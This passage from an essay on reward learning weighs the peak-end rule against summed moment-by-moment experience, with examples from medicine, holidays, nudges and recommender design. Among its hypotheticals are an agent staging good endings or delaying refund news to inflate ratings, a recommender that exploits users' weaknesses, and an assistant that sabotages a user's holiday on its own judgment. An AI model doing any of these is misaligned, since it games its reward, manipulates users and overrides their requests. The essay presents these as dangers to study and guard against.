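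An agent that maximised remembered scores could even choose a painful operation because the patient would forget it. Suppose a patient can have an hour of surgery without anaesthetic, at −9 throughout, followed by complete amnesia, or the same surgery under anaesthetic, followed by a sore throat that they will remember as a −1. If the forgotten hour scores 0, the agent picks the surgery without anaesthetic, which contains 32,400 units of pain when each second counts separately.

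The problem arises in practice with sedation, because some sedatives leave patients responsive during a procedure but with little memory of it. These patients could later give reassuring ratings even if they had been in pain. A learner that corrects for peak-end effects couldn't infer the forgotten pain from those ratings, and would need reports or observations made during the procedure.

For anyone who shares Pollock's reaction, the example shows that forgotten pain still counts, but not that memories are worthless. Pollock also considers a question Kahneman used, about where people would go on holiday if they knew they would forget the trip. He would normally choose a challenging hike in Newfoundland, but would probably choose a tropical beach if he were going to forget it. Some of what he wants from the hike seems to depend on remembering it, and a sum of how he felt that stopped on the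 last day would leave that out.

### Whose memory is at stake

Most of the case for deferring to memory depends on people having to live with the memory, as a traveller who rates a holiday does. That part of the case does not apply to a paid labeller who watches a ten-second clip of a robot. The way the clip ended will hardly affect the labeller's satisfaction with life, and the labeller is unlikely to relive it months later. A labeller who has to watch something disturbing may remember it for years. That is a reason to protect labellers from such material, but it has no bearing on how well the robot behaved.

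The labeller's judgment can still deserve respect, because the labeller may understand the task better than the learner does. A labeller who gives the ending extra weight because it shows whether the robot succeeded, as with the dropped parcel, is not making a memory error. But the designer should then reward success whenever it happens, rather than whatever comes last.

Comparisons in which the success comes before the end can show whether labellers follow the peak-end rule or care mainly about the success. For example, one robot might deliver a parcel at the third of four moments, then scrape a wall as it leaves (moment rewards 2, 2, 9 and −1), while another never delivers its parcel but parks neatly (2, 2, 2 and 5). With w = ½, their peak-end scores are 4 and 5, so a labeller who follows the rule prefers the second robot, while one who cares mainly about the delivery prefers the first.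 If most labels in pairs like this favour the robot that delivered, the designer can reward the agent for delivering parcels and need not have it maximise a peak-end score.

People who rate their own conversations with a chatbot are an intermediate case. They lived through the conversation, but many will have more use for the answer than for any memory of the exchange. If the conversation ended badly, the main harm is probably that they left without the answer they needed.

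Some labellers judge on behalf of someone else who will live through the result, for example when a contractor compares two itineraries that an assistant has drafted for a traveller. The memory that matters here is the traveller's, and the contractor can only guess at it. The contractor may give peaks and endings as much weight as the traveller would, just as the doctor and nurse in the colonoscopy study judged pain much as their patients did. But the designer still wouldn't know whether the traveller endorses this weighting or how often they will think about the trip. A designer who wants to defer to travellers' memories should ask the travellers, preferably some time after they get home.

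## Paternalism, consent and manipulation

Asking people what they want does not settle how far an agent may depart from their answer. An agent that corrects for peak-end effects can override a request on the grounds that the person would be better off with something else. Deferring to the labels instead lets an agent raise its score by arranging a good peak and ending while the rest of the episode gets worse.

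### Correcting a stated preference

Economists faced this problem before designers of reward learners did, because people's choices often contradict each other. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) examine a common response, which is to treat the contradictions as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them. They call this preference purification, a term from the philosopher Daniel Hausman.

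One method they discuss closely resembles a correcting learner. A doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about medical risks. The answers are inconsistent under the standard theory of rational choice. The method estimates how the patient distorts probabilities and how much more heavily the patient weighs losses than gains. It then replaces both estimates with the values the theory prescribes and picks the treatment this corrected patient would prefer. A correcting learner treats the peak-end weight in much the same way.

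Infante and colleagues object that such methods treat people as if an "inner rational agent" sat inside a shell of faulty psychology. Purification only works if error-free reasoning would give each person one consistent set of preferences, and they see no general reason to expect that. In their example, Joe takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria, depending on which is displayed more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes but unlimited knowledge, memory and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much healthier the fruit would be, but these facts may not determine how to weigh enjoyment against health. If they don't, he makes no error by taking whichever is displayed more prominently.

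A SuperReasoner who had done both cold-water trials would remember all 150 seconds accurately and would probably choose the short one. But a traveller with perfect memory would still have to decide how much a wonderful last evening should count against four dull days.

Hausman replied that we can recognise some mistakes without assuming an inner agent. If Joe cares about his health and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, we can infer that fruit would have been better for him. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answer that Joe might regret either choice. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but he might also have regretted eating the cheaper fruit if he had brought too little money to the cafeteria and had to settle for it.

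*Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* gives up purified preferences but still holds that people can choose badly, and it defends a different standard for judging when they do. A designer could likewise say openly that less pain is better for people, without claiming that they secretly want it. This is more honest than purification, but the designer then has to defend the standard.

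The objection is weaker where nearly everyone accepts the same ranking. Infante and colleagues grant that a customer who picks the more expensive of two energy tariffs for the same supply has probably made a mistake, because people prefer to pay less. The cold-water choice is similar if the student wanted as little pain as possible. The holiday is more like the choice between cake and fruit, because reasonable people can disagree about how much an ending should matter.

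### Which self does the judging

In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defend nudges, which are ways of presenting options that steer people without removing any. They say nudges should make people "better off, as judged by themselves". In *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'* (2017), Sunstein explains that this phrase is meant to limit paternalism, not to deny it. He compares a good nudge to a satnav, which has better information about the route than the driver but lets the driver choose the destination.

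Correcting for peak-end effects meets this standard when a student wants the least pain and misremembers which trial had less, but it substitutes a different goal when the student cares about how an experience ends.

The standard works best when people judge an intervention the same way before and after it. Sunstein gives the example of a man with heart disease who wants to take his medicine but tends to forget, and is glad when his doctor sends him reminders. The standard works less well when the intervention shapes the later judgment. Sunstein imagines Mary, who is automatically enrolled in a cheap health plan with limited cover. She likes it and doesn't switch, but she would also have liked an expensive plan with better cover if she had started in that one.

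Sunstein concludes that the standard can still rule out plans Mary would dislike, but that choosing between the two requires either comparing her welfare under each directly or evidence of what well-informed people pick when they choose actively. Paul and Sunstein's *As Judged by Themselves* (2025) finds the same gap in decisions about life-changing experiences, where people might be happy whatever they choose. Sugden's *‘Better off, as judged by themselves’* (2017) argues that *Nudge* switches between two interpretations of the phrase and would have been less persuasive if it had kept to either.

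A person may judge a painful episode differently before, during and after it. Kahneman and colleagues expect that few patients would agree beforehand to extra pain to improve a later memory. A student offered a dry towel after a minute in the cold water would probably have taken it, yet afterwards most of the students preferred the longer trial. Kahneman and colleagues note that people usually trust a choice more when it comes from experience than from a description, but that the students' preference also came from a faulty way of evaluating experience. They doubt there is a simple answer to which preference should have authority.

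A person's view of which of their selves to trust may depend on context. Infante and colleagues make this point in reply to a prominent defender of purification, who suggested to them privately that the person could decide. They argue that Joe's idea of his true self may also depend on whether he is in the cafeteria or in front of the mirror. *The self-unalignment problem*, an essay on aligning AI with people whose own goals conflict, similarly argues that adding people's preferences about their preferences moves the conflict to those higher-level preferences without resolving it.

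The essay also gives an extreme example of correction. A user asks an AI assistant to find a nice holiday destination for a couple. The assistant simulates years of the user's inner dialogue, concludes that the user would, on reflection, want to end the relationship, and books somewhere horrible to provoke a quarrel. Even if its prediction were right, the assistant would not have done what the user asked.

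### The doctor's extra minutes

Kahneman and colleagues asked in 1993 whether a doctor may add milder pain to the end of a procedure if the only benefit is a better memory of it. The later colonoscopy trial, which added minutes to the end of the procedure, suggested a medical benefit as well, since patients who remember the procedure as less unpleasant may be more willing to return for screening. Redelmeier and colleagues cite estimates that a 50-year-old has a 2.5% risk of dying of colorectal cancer and that about a fifth of women who refuse further mammograms give the pain of earlier ones as their only reason.

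Few patients would get this medical benefit. Among those least likely to return, Redelmeier and colleagues estimate that the milder ending would bring back one additional patient for every nine treated. Of the other eight, about three would have returned anyway and five would stay away regardless. All nine would have the instrument inside them for up to three minutes longer. For patients who were likely to return anyway, a better memory would have to justify the extra time by itself. The one-in-nine estimate is also uncertain, because it comes from a subgroup of a trial that found no clear difference overall.

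The trial came close to prolonging the examination without asking the patients. They had given written consent to the study and a hospital ethics committee had approved it, but nobody told them when the extra interval began, and the staff stayed in position so that the patients wouldn't notice. A doctor who did this in ordinary practice would have neither the study consent nor the committee's approval. The patient would go through discomfort that contributes nothing to the examination, for a reason they might reject if they knew it.

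*Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* calls the rule a mental shortcut. A doctor who secretly relied on it would exploit patients' failure to use their knowledge of how long the procedure lasted. Patients who found out might also trust the doctor less and avoid the screening that the longer procedure was meant to encourage.

The doctor could ask patients first, explaining that the extra minutes will be mildly uncomfortable, won't help today's examination, and may make the procedure seem less bad in retrospect. Many patients would probably decline. But those who know they put off unpleasant appointments might accept, as people accept other help with self-control. In Sunstein's online survey of about 200 people, 70% said they had a self-control issue. Asking also lets patients who would return anyway skip the extra minutes.

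The doctor has to ask before sedation, because almost nine in ten patients in the trial received the sedative midazolam. The explanation also shouldn't imply that pain matters less if the patient will forget it. *Amnesia, Anesthesia, and Warranted Fear* argues that expecting a drug to erase the memory of a painful procedure gives a patient no reason to fear the procedure less.

The milder ending improved the colonoscopy patients' memory of the procedure even though they rated their pain every minute, but they didn't know it was meant to influence their memory. Nobody knows whether it would still work on patients who had been told its purpose.

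A doctor who always removes the instrument as soon as the examination is done inflicts no unnecessary pain and keeps nothing from the patient. But some patients may not return, and a few of those may have a cancer that screening would have caught. The doctor can encourage patients to return by sending reminders, which cause no pain. Redelmeier and colleagues also recommend being especially gentle at the end of a procedure, which need not prolong it.

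Asking patients first seems the best of the three options. It keeps most of the possible medical benefit, because patients who would gain can still accept. It also lets patients decide whether to accept discomfort now for a better memory later, since they are the ones who experience both. If the effect depended on secrecy, that would be a reason to give up the practice rather than conceal it.

A deferring agent could end up adding milder endings to procedures without asking patients, even if nobody chose that policy. If it trained on patients' ratings and controlled the length of the procedure, it would learn that milder endings raise the ratings and would add them for every patient.

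### Better endings and worse episodes

Deferring is supposed to respect people's judgments, but it also gives the agent a reason to influence those judgments. Suppose one version of a service gives a customer ten moments at 7, and another gives nine moments at 1 and then one at 8. Under the peak-end rule, the first version scores 7 and the second scores 8, whatever the weight on the peak, although the moments add up to 70 in the first and only 17 in the second. The agent can therefore neglect nine tenths of the service as long as the last part is excellent.

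Some tactics wouldn't require an excellent moment. A customer-service agent that has already approved a refund could hold back the news until its last message so that the conversation ends well. It could also ask for a rating right after a pleasant exchange and leave the difficult part for later.

A good ending is not manipulative in itself. Guests enjoy an especially good dessert at a restaurant, and most wouldn't mind learning that the chef had planned to end the meal that way. The customer waiting for a refund would mind, because the delay makes the conversation worse and serves only to improve the rating. Asking whether people would object to a tactic if they knew about it is a useful test, but it can miss some cases, because people can approve of a tactic because it has changed what they want. Sunstein accepts that approval after the fact may be little comfort in such cases, and cites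 the end of George Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother.

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated what happens when a system knows people's weaknesses but doesn't share their goals. Each day, a recommender picks one of 1,000 videos for a user and gets a reward if the user watches to the end. Five features of a video concern what the user enjoys, such as its genre and characters. Another five concern tricks that keep people watching, such as cliffhangers. The chance of a complete viewing is

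P(watched to the end) = e^(−a − b)

where a measures how far the video is from the user's preferences and b how far it is from the tricks that work on that user (both are squared distances). The user's benefit is 10 − 100a, where zero is the value of whatever else they would have been doing. The tricks therefore affect whether the user keeps watching but not whether it was worth their time. Two invented videos show the conflict:

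| | a | b | Chance of being watched to the end | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good video, few tricks | 0.05 | 0.80 | 43% | +5 |
| Worse video, well-chosen tricks | 0.15 | 0.10 | 78% | −5 |

In the simulation, a recommender that knew everything about the user and maximised complete viewings got its videos watched about 77% of the time, but the user's benefit was about −2.4, worse than with no video. A recommender that always picked the video the user would like best got its videos watched only 46% of the time, but the user's benefit was about +3.

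Gorman and Armstrong also tested recommenders that started with partial knowledge. Those that knew only the user's preferences did the least harm at first, while those that knew only the user's irrationalities began by exploiting them as much as possible. They conclude that it is safer for a system to learn values directly than to learn people's biases and then deduce their values from behaviour.

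This warning applies to correcting as well as deferring, because a correcting learner also has to model the peak-end weighting. Anyone who obtains that model could use it to design endings that produce high ratings. But the simulation suggests that a recommender's objective matters more than what it knows about the user. All the recommenders that maximised viewings moved towards the same bad result as they learned about the user, whatever they had known at the start, while the one that served the user's preferences did well. The numbers come from formulas that Gorman and Armstrong chose, so they illustrate the danger without measuring it.

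A designer who corrects for peak-end effects can reduce the risk by using the label model only to recover moment rewards, and keeping it out of the agent that acts on those rewards. Using reports that people make during an episode would be even safer, because a learner can add them up without modelling memory. An agent that defers to the labels lacks this protection, because staging raises the score it is meant to maximize. *The self-unalignment problem* describes a system that goes further by learning how a person forms judgments and then trying to change that process to win approval.

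### Limiting what the agent may trade away

A designer could have the agent maximise the remembered score while requiring the sum of moment rewards to stay above a floor. In the earlier example of a five-day holiday with a fixed budget, a small sacrifice in the sum produces a large gain in the remembered score:

| Required share of the highest possible sum | Spending on each of the first four days | Spending on the last day | Sum | Remembered score |
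|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 7.07 | 1.41 |
| 95% | 1.26 | 4.96 | 6.72 | 2.23 |
| 90% | 0.93 | 6.28 | 6.36 | 2.51 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 8.00 | 5.66 | 2.83 |
| No floor | 0 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Giving up 5% of the sum raises the remembered score by more than half. A traveller who cares about both would probably accept that trade, but few would want to choose the last row.

For painful episodes, the equivalent is a limit on added pain. The cold-water trial's extra half minute adds 210 units to 480, an increase of 44%. A 27-minute colonoscopy with an average pain of 3.7 amounts to about 100 units, and the extra minutes add about 5, an increase of about 5%. A limit of 10% would rule out the longer cold-water trial but allow the doctor's extra minutes, if the patient agreed to them.

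A percentage limit can give absurd results, however. If a procedure lasted two hours at the same average pain, the same limit would let the doctor add 26 minutes. An absolute cap would prevent this. More fundamentally, the designer needs to know the moment rewards to enforce any floor on their sum, so this approach requires most of the information that full correction does. The agent will also push the sum down to the floor, as it does in every row of the table that has one, so if the learner overestimates the moment rewards, the real total will fall below the floor.

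### Defaults and settings

Designers could also use different standards for different kinds of episode. In *Torn Between Two Selves*, Huang (2014) argues that the law should give more weight to experiencing selves than to remembering selves when two conditions hold. The experiences must have chronic effects on health or stress, and either society must care about those effects more than the individual does, or people must care but not notice them, not remember them, or lack the self-control to act on them. Huang's examples include long commutes, unhealthy eating and sitting too much.

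An agent that defers to peak-end labels could harm a commuter. Suppose a driver can take a congested route, with 30 minutes at −2, or a longer one, with an hour at −2 followed by a pleasant street at +1. If the peak and end have equal weight, the routes score −2 and −0.5, so a deferring navigation system chooses the longer one. Over five working days, with two journeys a day, the driver spends about five more hours in traffic. No single journey seems bad enough to complain about, so the driver's ratings may never reveal the harm.

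Huang's argument doesn't apply to the cold-water trials, which had no lasting effects. For cancer screening, concern for health may favour the better memory, because the disease is the harm the patient doesn't notice. So "favour experience in medicine" would be too crude a default. A designer might use the sum for repeated strain and give more weight to memory for holidays and celebrations, but these categories overlap. A holiday can include a ten-hour flight, and a commute can be the only time a parent has alone with a child.

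Users could change a default that doesn't suit them, but many won't. In another of Sunstein's examples, a government switches George from coal power to slightly more expensive wind power unless he opts out. He doesn't bother to, and says he likes wind power, although he had been content with coal. Many people will therefore keep whatever default they are given, and their later satisfaction is weak evidence that it was right. A better basis for defaults would be what people choose when they know how both standards work and have to pick one.

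Letting each user pick a standard, such as "the best days" or "the best memories", avoids imposing the majority's choice on everyone. It suits a personal assistant better than a reward learned from many contractors' labels, because the contractors won't live through the results. But a traveller might choose differently in an airport queue than when looking through old photographs, so the system should ask more than once and make the setting easy to change. It should also limit how bad the experience can get under any setting, because someone who chooses the best memories hasn't agreed to be miserable for the rest of the trip.

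### Showing people the record and asking again

Asking people to reconsider respects their judgment more than overriding it does, and gives them information that a quick rating may not reflect. But showing them a record of each moment, as suggested earlier for the cold-water students, takes their time, and many real episodes have no such record. A person also can't review hundreds of episodes this way, so a designer would have to reserve it for important choices or use it on a sample to check the label model.

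The display can also influence the answer, as it did when people saw profiles of two trials side by side, or graphs instead of numbers. A designer who knows these results can choose the display that produces the preferred answer, and would then be nudging people while appearing to consult them. Using several displays would at least show whether the answer depends on the display. If it does, the person may have no settled preference, as Infante and colleagues suspect of Joe.

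Some people will probably still prefer the longer trial. Suppose a student studies the graph, agrees that the longer trial contains more pain, hears the arguments on both sides and still asks for that trial. A designer can no longer attribute the choice to forgetting or inattention. If nothing the student could say would change the designer's mind, the designer is applying a view about what is good for people rather than correcting an error. That view might be right, but half a minute of harmless discomfort seems too little to justify refusing a competent adult's request.

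Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, proposes a presumption that regulators should respect choices that mainly affect the chooser, as long as these are adequately informed and sufficiently free from behavioural biases. This would usually support the student. The record can make the student's choice adequately informed, but whether the choice is sufficiently free from bias depends on whether caring about the ending counts as a bias, which is the point in dispute. The case for refusing would be stronger if the longer episode damaged the student's health or somebody else had to bear the pain.

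An agent can grant the request without holding the student to it, by starting the long trial and keeping a towel within reach. A student who takes the towel after a minute avoids the extra pain but loses the milder ending, and may later wish the agent had insisted. Some people might want it to insist, as some hand over their car keys before drinking. The agent would need their explicit permission in advance, and should still let them take their hand out if the pain is worse than they expected.
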